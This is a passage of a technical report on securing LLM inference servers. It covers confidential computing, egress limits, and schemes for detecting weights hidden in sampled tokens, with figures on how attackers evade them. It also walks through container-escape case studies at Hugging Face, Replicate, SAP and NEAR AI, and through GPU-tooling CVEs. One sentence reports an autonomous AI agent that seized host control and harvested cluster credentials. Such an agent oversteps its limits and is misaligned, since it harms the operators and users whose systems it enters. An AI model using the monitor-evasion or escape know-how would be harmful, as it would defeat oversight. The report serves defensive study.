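An administrator of the host who intercepts all of this gets only encrypted data.

The GPU also needs protection because it must hold the weights. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode and can receive encrypted data from a TEE on the CPU. An operator can instead attach an ordinary GPU to the TEE, but the data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design "is not airtight". The operator can also treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE, which is convenient for large programs such as vLLM but puts an entire operating system inside the protected area.

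All these designs assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, but a compromised inference server runs inside it. Attestation doesn't help, because it describes the software that the TEE loaded, not what an attacker has since made that software do. For example, a TEE running a version of vLLM affected by the malformed-media flaw CVE-2026-22778 would have passed attestation, because the operator had approved exactly that software. The key service would have released the key, and a malformed image could then have put the attacker's code in the same TEE as the decrypted weights.

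Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could run code in the trusted execution environment (TEE) by exploiting bugs in the code that parses inputs, or flaws in PyTorch, the container image or the kernel running there. They require the program in the TEE to do nothing with the weights beyond what inference needs, and an exploited program no longer meets that requirement.

One design is a partial exception because only the GPU can decrypt the data, and the programs on the main processor pass it along encrypted. An attacker who took over one of these programs would get encrypted weights, but might still be able to choose which code runs on the GPU. The design would therefore also need something like GIFT's list of approved GPU programs. vLLM doesn't currently work this way, because its front end handles unencrypted prompts on the main processor.

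Attackers can also target the key service. If it runs in the owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can change its policy and decrypt the weights without breaching the TEE. Running the service on the owner's machine avoids this, but building and protecting it is difficult. A third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave.

When an operator replaces a TEE program because of a flaw, the key service has to stop accepting the old version. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, exploit the known flaw and get the key through the service's normal release process.

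Confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect the inference server from the host, while namespaces protect the host from the server. Edgeless Systems combines them in Continuum, its confidential inference service. Continuum runs the inference server in a sandbox with restricted network access because customers can't verify the source of the server's container image, and the server might try to send their data to the service provider. Such a sandbox must still let the server send replies, which could carry leaked data.

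### Limits on egress

Model weights are large, so limiting outbound traffic makes them harder to steal. The recipe's model has 60 GB of weights, which an attacker with unrestricted use of a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy out in 48 seconds. A limit of 1 MB per second stretches this to about 17 hours, which gives somebody a chance to notice. If the only way out is through the gateway and it cuts off replies at 100 KB, the attacker needs 600,000 replies, or 30 million at a more typical 2 KB each.

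The limit could be much lower than 1 MB per second. Senges's server generated less than 1 KB of English text per second. A limit of 4 KB per second would let all four conversation slots run at that speed, and sending the 60 GB would take almost six months. The gateway would have to measure only the text, since streaming formats can wrap each token in a few hundred bytes of other data. Parsing replies from a server that may be hostile is risky, so a separate, unprivileged program could do the measuring.

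The operator of a large service has to limit the total data that leaves all servers with access to the same model, as well as the data that leaves each one. Otherwise, an attacker who controls 100 copies of the same server can take a hundredth of the weights from each. The operator also has to watch for accounts that receive unusual amounts of text. These limits can't protect small secrets, such as a password or one user's prompt, because a single reply can contain them.

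Anthropic introduced egress limits for its models in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 protections* called them "preliminary" and listed them among more than 100 security controls. (ASL-3 is the company's name for a stricter set of safeguards.) The limits are meant to block unusual traffic before a full copy of the weights can leave. The company expected to get them low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had "significantly compromised" its systems. Setting up the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

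The egress limits were still in place in 2026. The February Risk Report lists them first among ten notable controls on weights, and says only that they slow the removal of "multi-terabyte" weights and make it easier to detect. A commentary on the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that egress limits are again among the ten controls, and that the public version withholds caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Anthropic has published neither the limits nor a test of them, so outsiders can't tell how close the company has come to its 2025 goal.

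### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

An attacker who can send only normal-looking text can still hide data in it. At many points in a reply, several next tokens would be plausible, and the attacker can choose among them to encode the bits of a file. A filter for long strings of digits or strange wording won't detect this.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect the theft of model weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In one common method of choosing a token, the server adds a random number, generated from a seed, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore work out which token an honest server should have picked.

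The gateway logs each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample. Instead of generating the replies again, the server runs the model once over the whole text to get the scores for every position, then compares each token with the expected one. This typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generation does. The sample can be small, because if 1% of 500 million daily messages carried hidden data, checking 0.02% of all messages would find 1,000 of them on average.

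Honest servers don't always produce the same tokens, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their work. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The verifier therefore accepts any token that such noise could plausibly have produced. If it would accept *n* tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ *n* bits there, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Adding this up over a reply gives an upper limit on how much the reply can leak under any encoding. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token.

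Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic without being detected, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that produces 1 TB of text a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in the abstract but 0.01% later, a large difference for an operator who has to investigate the alarms.

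This helps less the more text a service sends out. Using 0.5% of the traffic, an attacker who controlled all of the same large service's servers and could collect all the replies could extract a 60 GB model in about 12 days. With a single server like Senges's, it would take over 400 years.

The calculation holds only if the gateway, logs and verification server are trustworthy, the attacker cannot predict which replies the verifier will check, and there is no other way to get data out. The channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found between GPU partitions would violate the last condition. An operator therefore needs strong network isolation before this kind of check is much use.

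Rinberg and colleagues, whose method sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, deliberately left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. In simulated streams of 250 replies, when the attacker didn't know the seed, this rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The attacker had used only high-ranked tokens, which count as suspicious at worst, while ordinary rounding noise occasionally produced a "dangerous" one. This is evidence against that alarm rule more than against the underlying method, but it suggests that the 0.5% limit holds only if operators also react to an unusual number of suspicious tokens.

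Their replacement gathers evidence across replies. Simply counting replies with a mismatch would not work, since 41% to 87% of honest replies contained at least one. The new test looks at how far ahead the expected token was, because noise rarely overturns a wide lead. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and after each reply multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contained a mismatch at a wide enough lead and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies do so, and λ is a stake that depends only on earlier replies. The full test averages seven such scores for different leads. On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so it rarely reaches the alarm threshold of 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and the serving software stay similar to those used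 to estimate q.

The test detected an attacker who didn't know the seed in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to detect, because they could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the test detected such an attacker hiding 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had more natural noise, it never detected one within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token.

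At that rate, leaking 60 GB of weights would take 16 trillion tokens. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or 17 replies of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. Keeping such secrets off the server is therefore better than relying on detecting them as they leave.

### Retrieval databases, adapters and tool credentials

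User data raises the same question as weights: which program checks the permission, and could an intruder in the inference server bypass it?

Many services search a database for relevant documents and add passages from them to the prompt. The inference server needs only those passages, so the search should run in a separate program that checks what the user may read before it retrieves anything. Filtering the finished reply is too late, because the text has already been in the server's memory. If the inference server runs the search with one database password for all customers, an intruder on that server can read every customer's documents.

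Letting the server tell the database which customer it is acting for is hardly better, since an intruder can name any customer. The gateway could instead attach to each request a signed, short-lived token that identifies the user, and the database could verify the token. An intruder could then access only the documents of users who are active during the break-in.

The search often depends on a second model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that the database can find similar texts. That model also runs in an inference server, and every document passes through it when the operator builds the index. An intruder on that server could copy the whole collection without a database password. The server should run in its own container, separate from the server that answers users, with no network route to the outside.

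Some operators train a small adapter for each customer, a set of extra weights that customizes a shared model. One server can hold many adapters and apply the one specified in the request. The gateway should check that the customer is entitled to that adapter. This check stops customers from using each other's adapters, but an intruder on the server can still copy every adapter that the server can open. Egress limits offer little protection because a 100 MB adapter can be copied out in under two minutes at 1 MB per second. A stolen adapter may also reproduce parts of any confidential documents it was trained on. The loader should therefore deliver only the adapters of customers assigned to that server, and customers with sensitive adapters should have a server to themselves.

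Tool credentials are easier to protect, because the agent uses them and the inference server never needs them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* favours limiting what an agent can do, with sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls, over supervising what it does. A proxy outside both the agent's sandbox and the inference server can apply the same approach to credentials by holding them, checking each call against the user's permissions and adding the credentials just before forwarding the call. An intruder in the inference server can still write a harmful call, but can't steal the credentials and use them later. This protection fails if users paste credentials into their prompts, or if the operator lets the inference server run tools itself with credentials from its own environment.

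### RAND's security levels

The most widely used scale for protecting weights comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. Rinberg and colleagues summarise its five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders
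- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations
- **SL5:** most of the top-priority operations by the most capable of them

For inference servers, the biggest step is from SL3 to SL4. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 wherever it is available. The trusted execution environment (TEE) has to resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights has to originate in the TEE and stay there, which effectively rules out an ordinary cloud key service. The code in the TEE has to be specified, audited and signed in advance, and the audit has to show that the code doesn't leak the weights. At SL5, RAND also recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights.

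Only the audit requirement addresses a compromised server, and it is the hardest to meet. vLLM and the software it depends on are very large, and the flaws from 2026 show that reviewers miss some. It might be more realistic to put only a small program in charge of the decrypted weights, much as GIFT puts its monitor in charge of prompts. Rinberg and colleagues present their verification scheme as another part of the move from SL3 to SL4.

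The leading companies haven't reached SL4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that both companies are at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) carried the same finding. This is consistent with Anthropic's published ASL-3 safeguards, which do not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has also stopped tying ASL-3 to a fixed list of required controls, which it found "overly rigid", so the label now describes a goal more than a configuration that outsiders could check.

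In September 2026, the company OPAQUE presented the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Even with real chips, approved hardware running a compromised inference server would receive the weights.

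## Case reports: what intruders reached from inference containers

Four published cases describe what intruders reached after running code in a container or server on an AI platform. Three are tests of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core that the cloud security company Wiz published in 2024. The research was authorised, and the companies have since fixed the flaws. In the fourth, real attackers broke into an inference server at NEAR AI in November 2026.

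In the cases described here, Wiz's researchers got out through a service the container could reach or a namespace it shared with a more trusted program. None of these routes required a kernel flaw. NEAR AI hasn't explained how its attackers moved beyond the server.

### Hugging Face: a route to the metadata service

Hugging Face hosts model files and also runs models for its users. Its Inference API lets visitors try a model on the site, and its Inference Endpoints give customers dedicated servers. Any user could upload a model and have Hugging Face load it.

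Wiz exploited pickle files, which can run code when unpacked and were a common format for PyTorch models. Hugging Face scanned these files and labelled suspicious ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format. The researchers copied gpt2, a small older language model, and added code that ran when the model loaded. They uploaded the modified model privately, and when they sent it a query, their code ran on Hugging Face's machines.

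They also made a version that answered ordinary questions normally, but treated a certain keyword as the start of a command and returned the command's output as the model's reply. Blocking the pod's outgoing connections would not have cut off this version, because it used the same channel as every legitimate request.

The code was running in a Kubernetes pod on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Wiz doesn't list the pod's namespaces, but nothing in its account suggests that the pod shared any of them with the host. The pod very probably had its own network namespace, because the fix Wiz proposed, a hop limit on the metadata service, would not stop a pod on the host's network from reaching that service.

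The pod could, however, reach the metadata service. The researchers continued in four steps:

1. From this service, they obtained the credentials for the machine's role in Amazon's cloud.
2. EKS accepts that role as proof that a request comes from one of the cluster's machines, so its holder can exchange it for a Kubernetes token with the machine's rights. The exchange also requires the cluster's name, which the researchers tried and failed to guess.
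3. They noticed that the role could, by default, list the cloud machines, and that a label on those machines contained the name.
4. With the token, they listed every pod in the cluster and read the secrets associated with their own pod.

Wiz's researchers then showed that an attacker could use such secrets to move further through the cluster. Wiz concludes that other customers' private models were within reach, which seems fair given that access, although the researchers don't report opening any.

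None of these steps took the process out of its namespaces, although Wiz's introduction attributes the result to "container escape techniques". The process sent requests from inside its container, and the cluster accepted them as coming from the host. The distinction matters to operators because a fully patched kernel and container runtime would have left this route open.

Blocking the pod's access to the metadata service, with either the hop limit or a firewall rule on the host, would have stopped the attack. Trimming the role's permissions would have helped less, because the researchers could have looked for the cluster's name without the right to list machines, and a machine in a Kubernetes cluster needs to read its pods' secrets to start them.

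Wiz found another weakness in Spaces, a Hugging Face service that hosts small AI applications. When the researchers ran code in a finished application, they found the environment "quite restrictive and isolated". They then ran their code during the build step, when Hugging Face assembles the application's container image. The build environment was connected to an internal image registry shared with other customers, and the researchers could read and overwrite every image in it.

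An attacker could have used this to alter a customer's application before it started, and even strict isolation of the running container would not have prevented it. The fix is to make the registry authenticate its callers and limit what each can overwrite. Inference servers have the same weakness if a shared job builds their images.

In its reply, Hugging Face confirmed that Wiz had found shortcomings in its "sandboxed compute environments". It said it had fixed all the issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run. It continued to accept pickle files, with scans and warnings, while promoting Safetensors, a safer format.

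Those repairs didn't cover every place where the company runs untrusted code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous AI agent ran code in a dataset-processing worker, gained host-level control, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and entered several internal clusters.

### Replicate: a shared network namespace

Replicate hosts models that its customers package as containers. Each container includes both the model and the inference server that answers HTTP requests. Because the service runs code that customers supply, nobody needs to exploit a software flaw to run code there.

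Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers uploaded their own container and ran as root inside it. The pod was not privileged, so they couldn't easily escape to the host, and it held no token for the Kubernetes API. They looked at the network instead, saw an open connection that belonged to a process in a different PID namespace, and concluded that their container had its own PID namespace but shared its network namespace with a neighbouring container.

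This is how Kubernetes pods work by default. The neighbour was a program Replicate calls "director". Replicate didn't trust the model container to communicate with its internal systems, so director did this on the model's behalf and passed it instructions.

Director kept an unencrypted connection open to Redis, an in-memory database. The researchers' container had the capabilities CAP_NET_RAW, which lets a process read and forge raw packets, and CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets it reconfigure the network. With these capabilities, the researchers could read everything that director and Redis sent each other.

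Redis required a password for new connections, and the researchers couldn't find it. But Redis checks the password only once per connection. After that, it accepts any command that arrives in packets with the right addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers, all of which are visible to someone watching the traffic. The researchers inserted their own commands into director's authenticated connection, and Redis executed them.

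The database held a queue of requests from many customers. Each entry contained the prompt, the model's identifier, details about the customer and an address for Replicate to notify about the result. The researchers used a request from their own second account to avoid touching anyone else's data. Redis didn't allow them to edit an entry in this kind of queue, so they removed the entry, changed its notification address and put it back. A server under their control then received the prompt and the reply, and they showed that the server could also change the reply.

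The PID namespace worked as intended in this case. Together with the mount namespace, it should have kept the researchers from reading director's memory and files, and so from getting the password. But they did not need the password, because they could use a connection that director had already authenticated with it. An operator who checks only whether the server can read its neighbour's secrets would have missed this problem.

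In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate staff members who sign as nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke write that the company knew this traffic needed encryption. It had postponed the work because it believed network isolation gave it more time, and had overlooked that the two containers shared a network namespace.

Either blocking raw network access or encrypting the traffic would have stopped the attack. Replicate removed the two capabilities from all model containers on 2 February 2024, less than 24 hours after Wiz advised it to. Since 20 February it has also encrypted all internal traffic from the pods that run models. According to nickstenning and colleagues, the company found no evidence that anyone other than Wiz had known of the flaw or used it.

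Removing capabilities is the easier of the two measures, and the launch recipe includes it. However, a hostile model can still connect to the neighbouring container's ports on the loopback interface. Putting the trusted program in a separate pod would remove that route too.

### SAP AI Core: a shared PID namespace and a borrowed user ID

SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models on a cluster that SAP manages. In Wiz's *SAPwned*, researchers with ordinary customer access submitted a training job, which SAP ran in a pod. As at Replicate, untrusted code ran in one container with a trusted helper beside it, although this pod was not an inference server.

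The helper was a proxy from Istio, which controls traffic between services in a cluster. All the pod's traffic was supposed to pass through the proxy, which blocked nearly everything. SAP also used an admission controller, which checks each pod's configuration before the pod starts. It prevented the researchers from running as root and rejected the other dangerous options they tried, but it allowed two settings that turned out to matter.

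The first was `shareProcessNamespace`, which put the researchers' container in the same PID namespace as the proxy. Under the kernel's rules, they could then read the proxy's configuration through `/proc`, including an access token for Istio's central server.

The other setting was the user ID. The controller refused 0, which is root, but accepted any other number, including 1337, the proxy's own. Istio uses firewall rules inside the pod to redirect traffic to the proxy. These rules exempt traffic from the proxy's user ID, because the proxy's own traffic would otherwise loop back to it. Once the researchers' code ran as user 1337, its traffic was exempt too, and it could send traffic anywhere on the internal network.

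Many services on that network trusted any program that could connect to them. The researchers found:

- a logging service that revealed the keys to its storage in Amazon's cloud, where it kept logs from SAP's services and from customers' pods
- six network file shares that required no login and held code and training data in folders labelled by customer
- the server component of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, which also required no login

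The Helm server was the most damaging exposure. It revealed credentials for SAP's internal stores of container images and software, with permission to change their contents. It also installed any package it received, so the researchers sent one that created a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

As administrators, the researchers could have opened other customers' pods and read the secrets those customers had stored with SAP. These included keys to the customers' accounts with Amazon and other providers, so an attacker could have reached systems that SAP didn't run. The researchers demonstrated this with the keys in their own account. According to Wiz, the research compromised no customer data.

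The user ID setting seems to have done more harm than the shared PID namespace. The shared namespace exposed a token that helped the researchers explore the environment, but the user ID removed the network limits, which let them reach file shares and a Helm server that required no credentials.

The most direct fix is to enforce network limits on the host, outside the pod, where the user ID of a process inside makes no difference. An operator can also choose the user ID instead of leaving it to the customer, and refuse shared PID namespaces. Kubernetes' standard security levels would not have blocked either setting, because even the strictest forbids only root among user IDs and none restricts PID sharing within a pod.

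Wiz puts more weight on the internal services, arguing that if they had required authentication, the bypass would have been a minor incident instead of a takeover. Both arguments are sound, and an operator who can't be sure they have found every such setting has good reason to act on both.

Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February. By 28 February, the researchers had bypassed that fix using two new flaws. SAP finished fixing all the flaws on 15 May.

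### NEAR AI: attackers in a confidential server

NEAR AI sells confidential inference. It runs open models in trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that even the company shouldn't be able to read customers' data. In November 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference server, to run their own code on one of the company's servers.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, describes what they reached:

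- **Requests on the server.** On 8 November, the attackers could have observed users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. The company doesn't state whether they did.
- **Account details.** From an internal system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already deprecated, they downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance information for some.
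- **Agents.** They accessed 18 agents on an older deployment that didn't use TEEs, and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs.
- **API keys.** Two customers' keys appeared in logs.

NEAR AI found no indication that the attackers had accessed stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It revoked all sessions and administrative credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and fixed SGLang on all its inference servers. It also reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests that no official fix was available at the time of the attack and that prompt updating would not have kept the attackers out.

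The exposure of confidential requests confirms that a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't protect data from a compromised program inside it, as NEAR AI acknowledges. The company had promised customers that nobody else could read their requests, and a bug in the serving software was enough to put that promise in doubt.

NEAR AI doesn't say what namespaces the server used, how the attackers got from the server to the rest of NEAR AI's infrastructure, or whether they used stolen credentials to do so. Any judgement about which control would have stopped them is therefore partly guesswork. The Private Chat system and the older agents both belonged to earlier products, and an inference server would seem to have little need to contact either. Blocking the server's outgoing connections would probably have made both harder to reach. But if the attackers took administrative credentials from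 the server and used them from elsewhere, that block would not have been enough, and the server should not have held the credentials.

Mount, PID and network namespaces could not have hidden the requests in any configuration, because the server was processing them. A design like GIFT, which gives the inference server only encrypted prompts, might have hidden them.

The report doesn't mention model weights. Stealing them would have done NEAR AI little harm, because anyone can download the weights of an open model. The same break-in would have been a greater risk to a company with secret weights.

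### What ordinary attackers look for

Wiz's researchers were deliberately trying to cross the boundary between customers. The attackers that security companies usually observe want credentials and computing power.

Most of this evidence concerns gateways, especially LiteLLM, which is open source and forwards requests to models from many providers. A LiteLLM gateway typically holds the providers' keys and a database password, but no model weights. The launch recipe sets up an inference server with the weights and without any keys, so findings about stolen keys apply to inference servers only where operators have added tokens or passwords, as they often do.

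Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe three intrusions that Microsoft investigated, none of them into an inference server.

In one case, attackers took over a LiteLLM gateway and searched its environment variables for anything resembling a key, token or password. They used the database password they found to copy the providers' keys and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also prepared the machine for mining cryptocurrency, removed competing miners and installed an SSH key so they could return. A PID namespace doesn't hinder the search for secrets, because the gateway's process is in the same namespace as the attackers' code.

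The attackers also ran a command to load a kernel module that speeds up mining. A container with Docker's default privileges can't load kernel modules. If the command succeeded, this gateway was either running outside a container or had far more privileges than it needed.

The intrusion into Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, is more relevant to namespaces. The operator had mounted the Docker socket into Kestra's environment, and the attackers used it to list the machine's other containers and read their environment variables, which can contain cloud keys and database passwords. Gund and Maniath don't report that the attackers also used the socket to start containers with access to the host. Leaving the socket unmounted would have kept the other containers' secrets from the attackers.

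The attack on RAGFlow, a program that searches documents for a language model, was quieter and involved no mining. The intruders changed the program's startup files so that it sent them every provider key users entered from then on. A read-only container image, as in the launch recipe, would have prevented the change to the files, but not a temporary change to the running program.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on decoy servers that the company set up. The decoys included Ollama, an inference server, but the attacks Wiz describes in detail were on gateways and tools for building agents. On LiteLLM decoys, attackers retrieved the master key from the program's memory, so keeping secrets out of files and environment variables isn't a complete defence. They also asked the gateway which model it was using, which Wiz interprets as a way to decide whether to steal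 the key, run up usage at the victim's expense or move on.

The attackers hid their miners well. One deleted the miner's files as soon as the miner started. Linux keeps a running program's file until the program ends, even if its path has been deleted, so the miner kept running, but a search of the disk would have found very little. Another attacker put the miner in a directory with the same name as the coding agent Claude Code's settings directory, which an administrator might expect to see on such a machine.

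The largest recorded campaign to include inference servers is the PoeLLM botnet. *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it had infected more than 3,400 servers since April, citing Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the network company Lumen. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama, according to *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026). Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a software development tool. Neither article gives separate figures for LiteLLM and Ollama, so the share of inference servers is unknown.

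Intruders most likely entered the LiteLLM servers through a flaw that the developers had fixed in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Infected servers mine cryptocurrency and search the internet for new victims. They get their control server's address from a poem on GitHub, in which four words stand for the address's four numbers. The operator changes the words when moving the control server.

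Black Lotus Labs warned that the botnet could also steal credentials and misuse the victims' AI models. Kapko notes that the lab was still investigating whether the operator had done anything beyond mining and scanning.

This botnet could do little with an inference server that had only a loopback interface. The malware couldn't read the poem, contact the control server, join a mining pool or scan for victims. If the operator allowed connections only to GitHub, the malware could look up the control server's address but not connect to it. An attacker could in principle pass instructions and results through the server's normal requests and replies, as Wiz did at Hugging Face, but a mass campaign has thousands of easier targets. Against this kind of attacker, the network namespace is probably the most valuable of the three.

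Two other measures in the recipe limit mining. The miners in Microsoft's cases used RandomX, a mining algorithm designed for CPUs, so a control group caps how much CPU time they can use. Gund and Maniath also recommend preventing programs from running in temporary directories, where attackers often put their files. The recipe does this for `/tmp`. With llama.cpp, an operator could try the same option on the cache volume, which is meant to hold only compiled GPU code.

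There is less evidence about inference servers specifically. Akamai, which runs a content delivery network, caught a backdoor on a decoy language-model server. The backdoor can install miners and run commands with the rights of the user who owns the Ollama process, so it can do more if that user is root than if it is an ordinary account without capabilities.

Some attackers don't need to run code on the server. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that made money from unauthorised access to AI services. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that several groups ran their own AI workloads through exposed servers as free, anonymous computing power. Namespaces don't prevent this kind of abuse, but a gateway that authenticates its clients does.

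Attackers don't always use the most valuable access they gain. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June the security company Darktrace saw a hijacked LiteLLM gateway mining cryptocurrency. The machine's role also gave it access to Amazon's hosted AI models, which could have been worth more. The campaign may have been automated, with nobody checking what each machine could do.

### The four cases compared

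| Case | How the code got in | Namespaces | What the intruders reached | What would have stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (research) | An uploaded model | No sign of sharing with the host | The machine's cloud role, a list of all pods, and their own pod's secrets | No route to the metadata service |
| Replicate (research) | A customer's container | Mount and PID separate; network shared with a trusted helper | A queue of many customers' requests, where they could read prompts and replies and change replies | No raw network access, or an encrypted connection |
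| SAP AI Core (research) | A customer's training job | Mount separate; PID and network shared with the proxy | Control of the cluster, with customers' data and cloud keys | Network limits enforced outside the pod; logins on internal services |
| NEAR AI (real attack) | A flaw in SGLang | Unpublished | Possibly live requests, including confidential ones; about 100 users' details; 18 agents; two API keys | For the spread, probably network limits and no stored credentials; for live requests, no namespace |

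These cases can't show how often isolation fails, because Wiz chose platforms that run strangers' code as a business and published tests that had succeeded. A company that runs one trusted model on its own machines gives outsiders much less opportunity to attack.

Operators seldom report successful containment, because they may not notice an attacker who lands in a well-isolated container, finds nothing useful and leaves, and they have little reason to announce it if they do. The published failures include some signs of containment, such as the restrictive environment around running applications in Hugging Face Spaces and the Replicate pod that the researchers couldn't easily escape. Nobody has counted such cases across many operators.

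The companies' own accounts also warrant some caution. Replicate and NEAR AI both report finding no evidence of certain kinds of access, but the strength of that finding depends on how much they logged. NEAR AI published its account the day after the attackers could have observed live requests.

Decoys are also biased toward attackers who scan the internet for easy targets. A skilled group that wanted a particular company's weights would have no reason to attack one. None of the cases here includes a confirmed theft of secret weights from an inference server, but this is weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because the thieves would have reason to keep quiet and the victims might not know.

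The cases are also a poor test of the namespaces themselves, because intruders take the easiest way out, and Wiz's researchers found ways that didn't require breaking a namespace. Where no such way exists, intruders can attack the software that enforces the isolation, as Wiz later did at Replicate through a flaw in NVIDIA's container software. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) concludes that containers "should not be a sole security barrier".

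## Published flaws that break the isolation

Even if an operator follows every step of the launch recipe, the isolation still depends on four pieces of software that have more rights than the inference server, and researchers have found serious flaws in all of them. The container runtime creates the namespaces, NVIDIA's tools make the GPU available inside them, and the kernel and the GPU driver handle the server's requests while it runs.

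Like the case reports, these flaws show how the isolation can fail but not how often it does. The number of published flaws depends on how many people look for them and how good their tools are. Comparing what an attacker needs to exploit each flaw is more informative, because someone who has taken over a running server often lacks those things.

| Flaw | What failed | What the attacker needs | What helps besides the fix |
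|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA's container tools | Control of the container image | Trusted images; a newer way of attaching the GPU |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA's container tools | Control of the container image | Trusted images; turning off one setup step |
| Three runc flaws, 2025 | Container runtime | Influence over the image or its mounts | Trusted images; a runtime without root rights |
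| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Kernel | Code in the container | Blocking one type of socket |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Kernel | Code in the container | Neither a user namespace nor a standard seccomp filter |
| CVE-2026-23111 | Kernel | The ability to create user namespaces | A seccomp filter that refuses new namespaces |
| CVE-2025-38617 | Kernel | One network capability | Removing capabilities and refusing new namespaces |
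| Two NVIDIA driver flaws | GPU driver | Access to the GPU's device files | Leaving out device files the server can do without |

### The tools that attach the GPU

When Docker starts a container, a program called runc creates the namespaces and launches the server. After the mount namespace exists, but before the container's other restrictions take effect, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit mounts the GPU's device files and driver libraries. In a standard Docker installation, this step runs as root on the host and works on a file tree that came from the container image, so whoever wrote the image can plant files that make the step do something unintended.

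CVE-2024-0132 is a flaw in how the NVIDIA Container Toolkit mounts libraries. For compatibility, the toolkit looks in one directory of the image for NVIDIA libraries and mounts each of them at a second location in the container. According to Wiz, whose researchers found the flaw, the toolkit first resolves all the paths, which is supposed to keep them inside the container, and then mounts the files one at a time. But a mount can change where the remaining paths lead. In the researchers' image, the first mount covered the library directory with different contents. The second path had led to an ordinary file when the toolkit resolved it, but now led to a symbolic link that pointed out of the container. The kernel followed the link and mounted the host's entire file tree inside the container.

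That mount was read-only, so the researchers could read the host's files but not change them. However, a read-only mount doesn't prevent a process from connecting to a Unix socket. They connected to the Docker socket and used it to start a container with full privileges, which gave them control of the host.

NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* lists NVIDIA Container Toolkit 1.16.1 and earlier as affected in their default configuration. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 fixed both the original flaw and the bypass, CVE-2025-23359. Wiz also found that the flaw let an image mount host directories under gVisor, a sandbox that handles most of a container's system calls itself. gVisor is normally much harder to escape, but the error occurred during container setup, outside the sandbox.

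The flaw doesn't affect systems that attach the GPU through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer standard that bypasses the faulty code. The launch recipe uses CDI, so it would have avoided this flaw.

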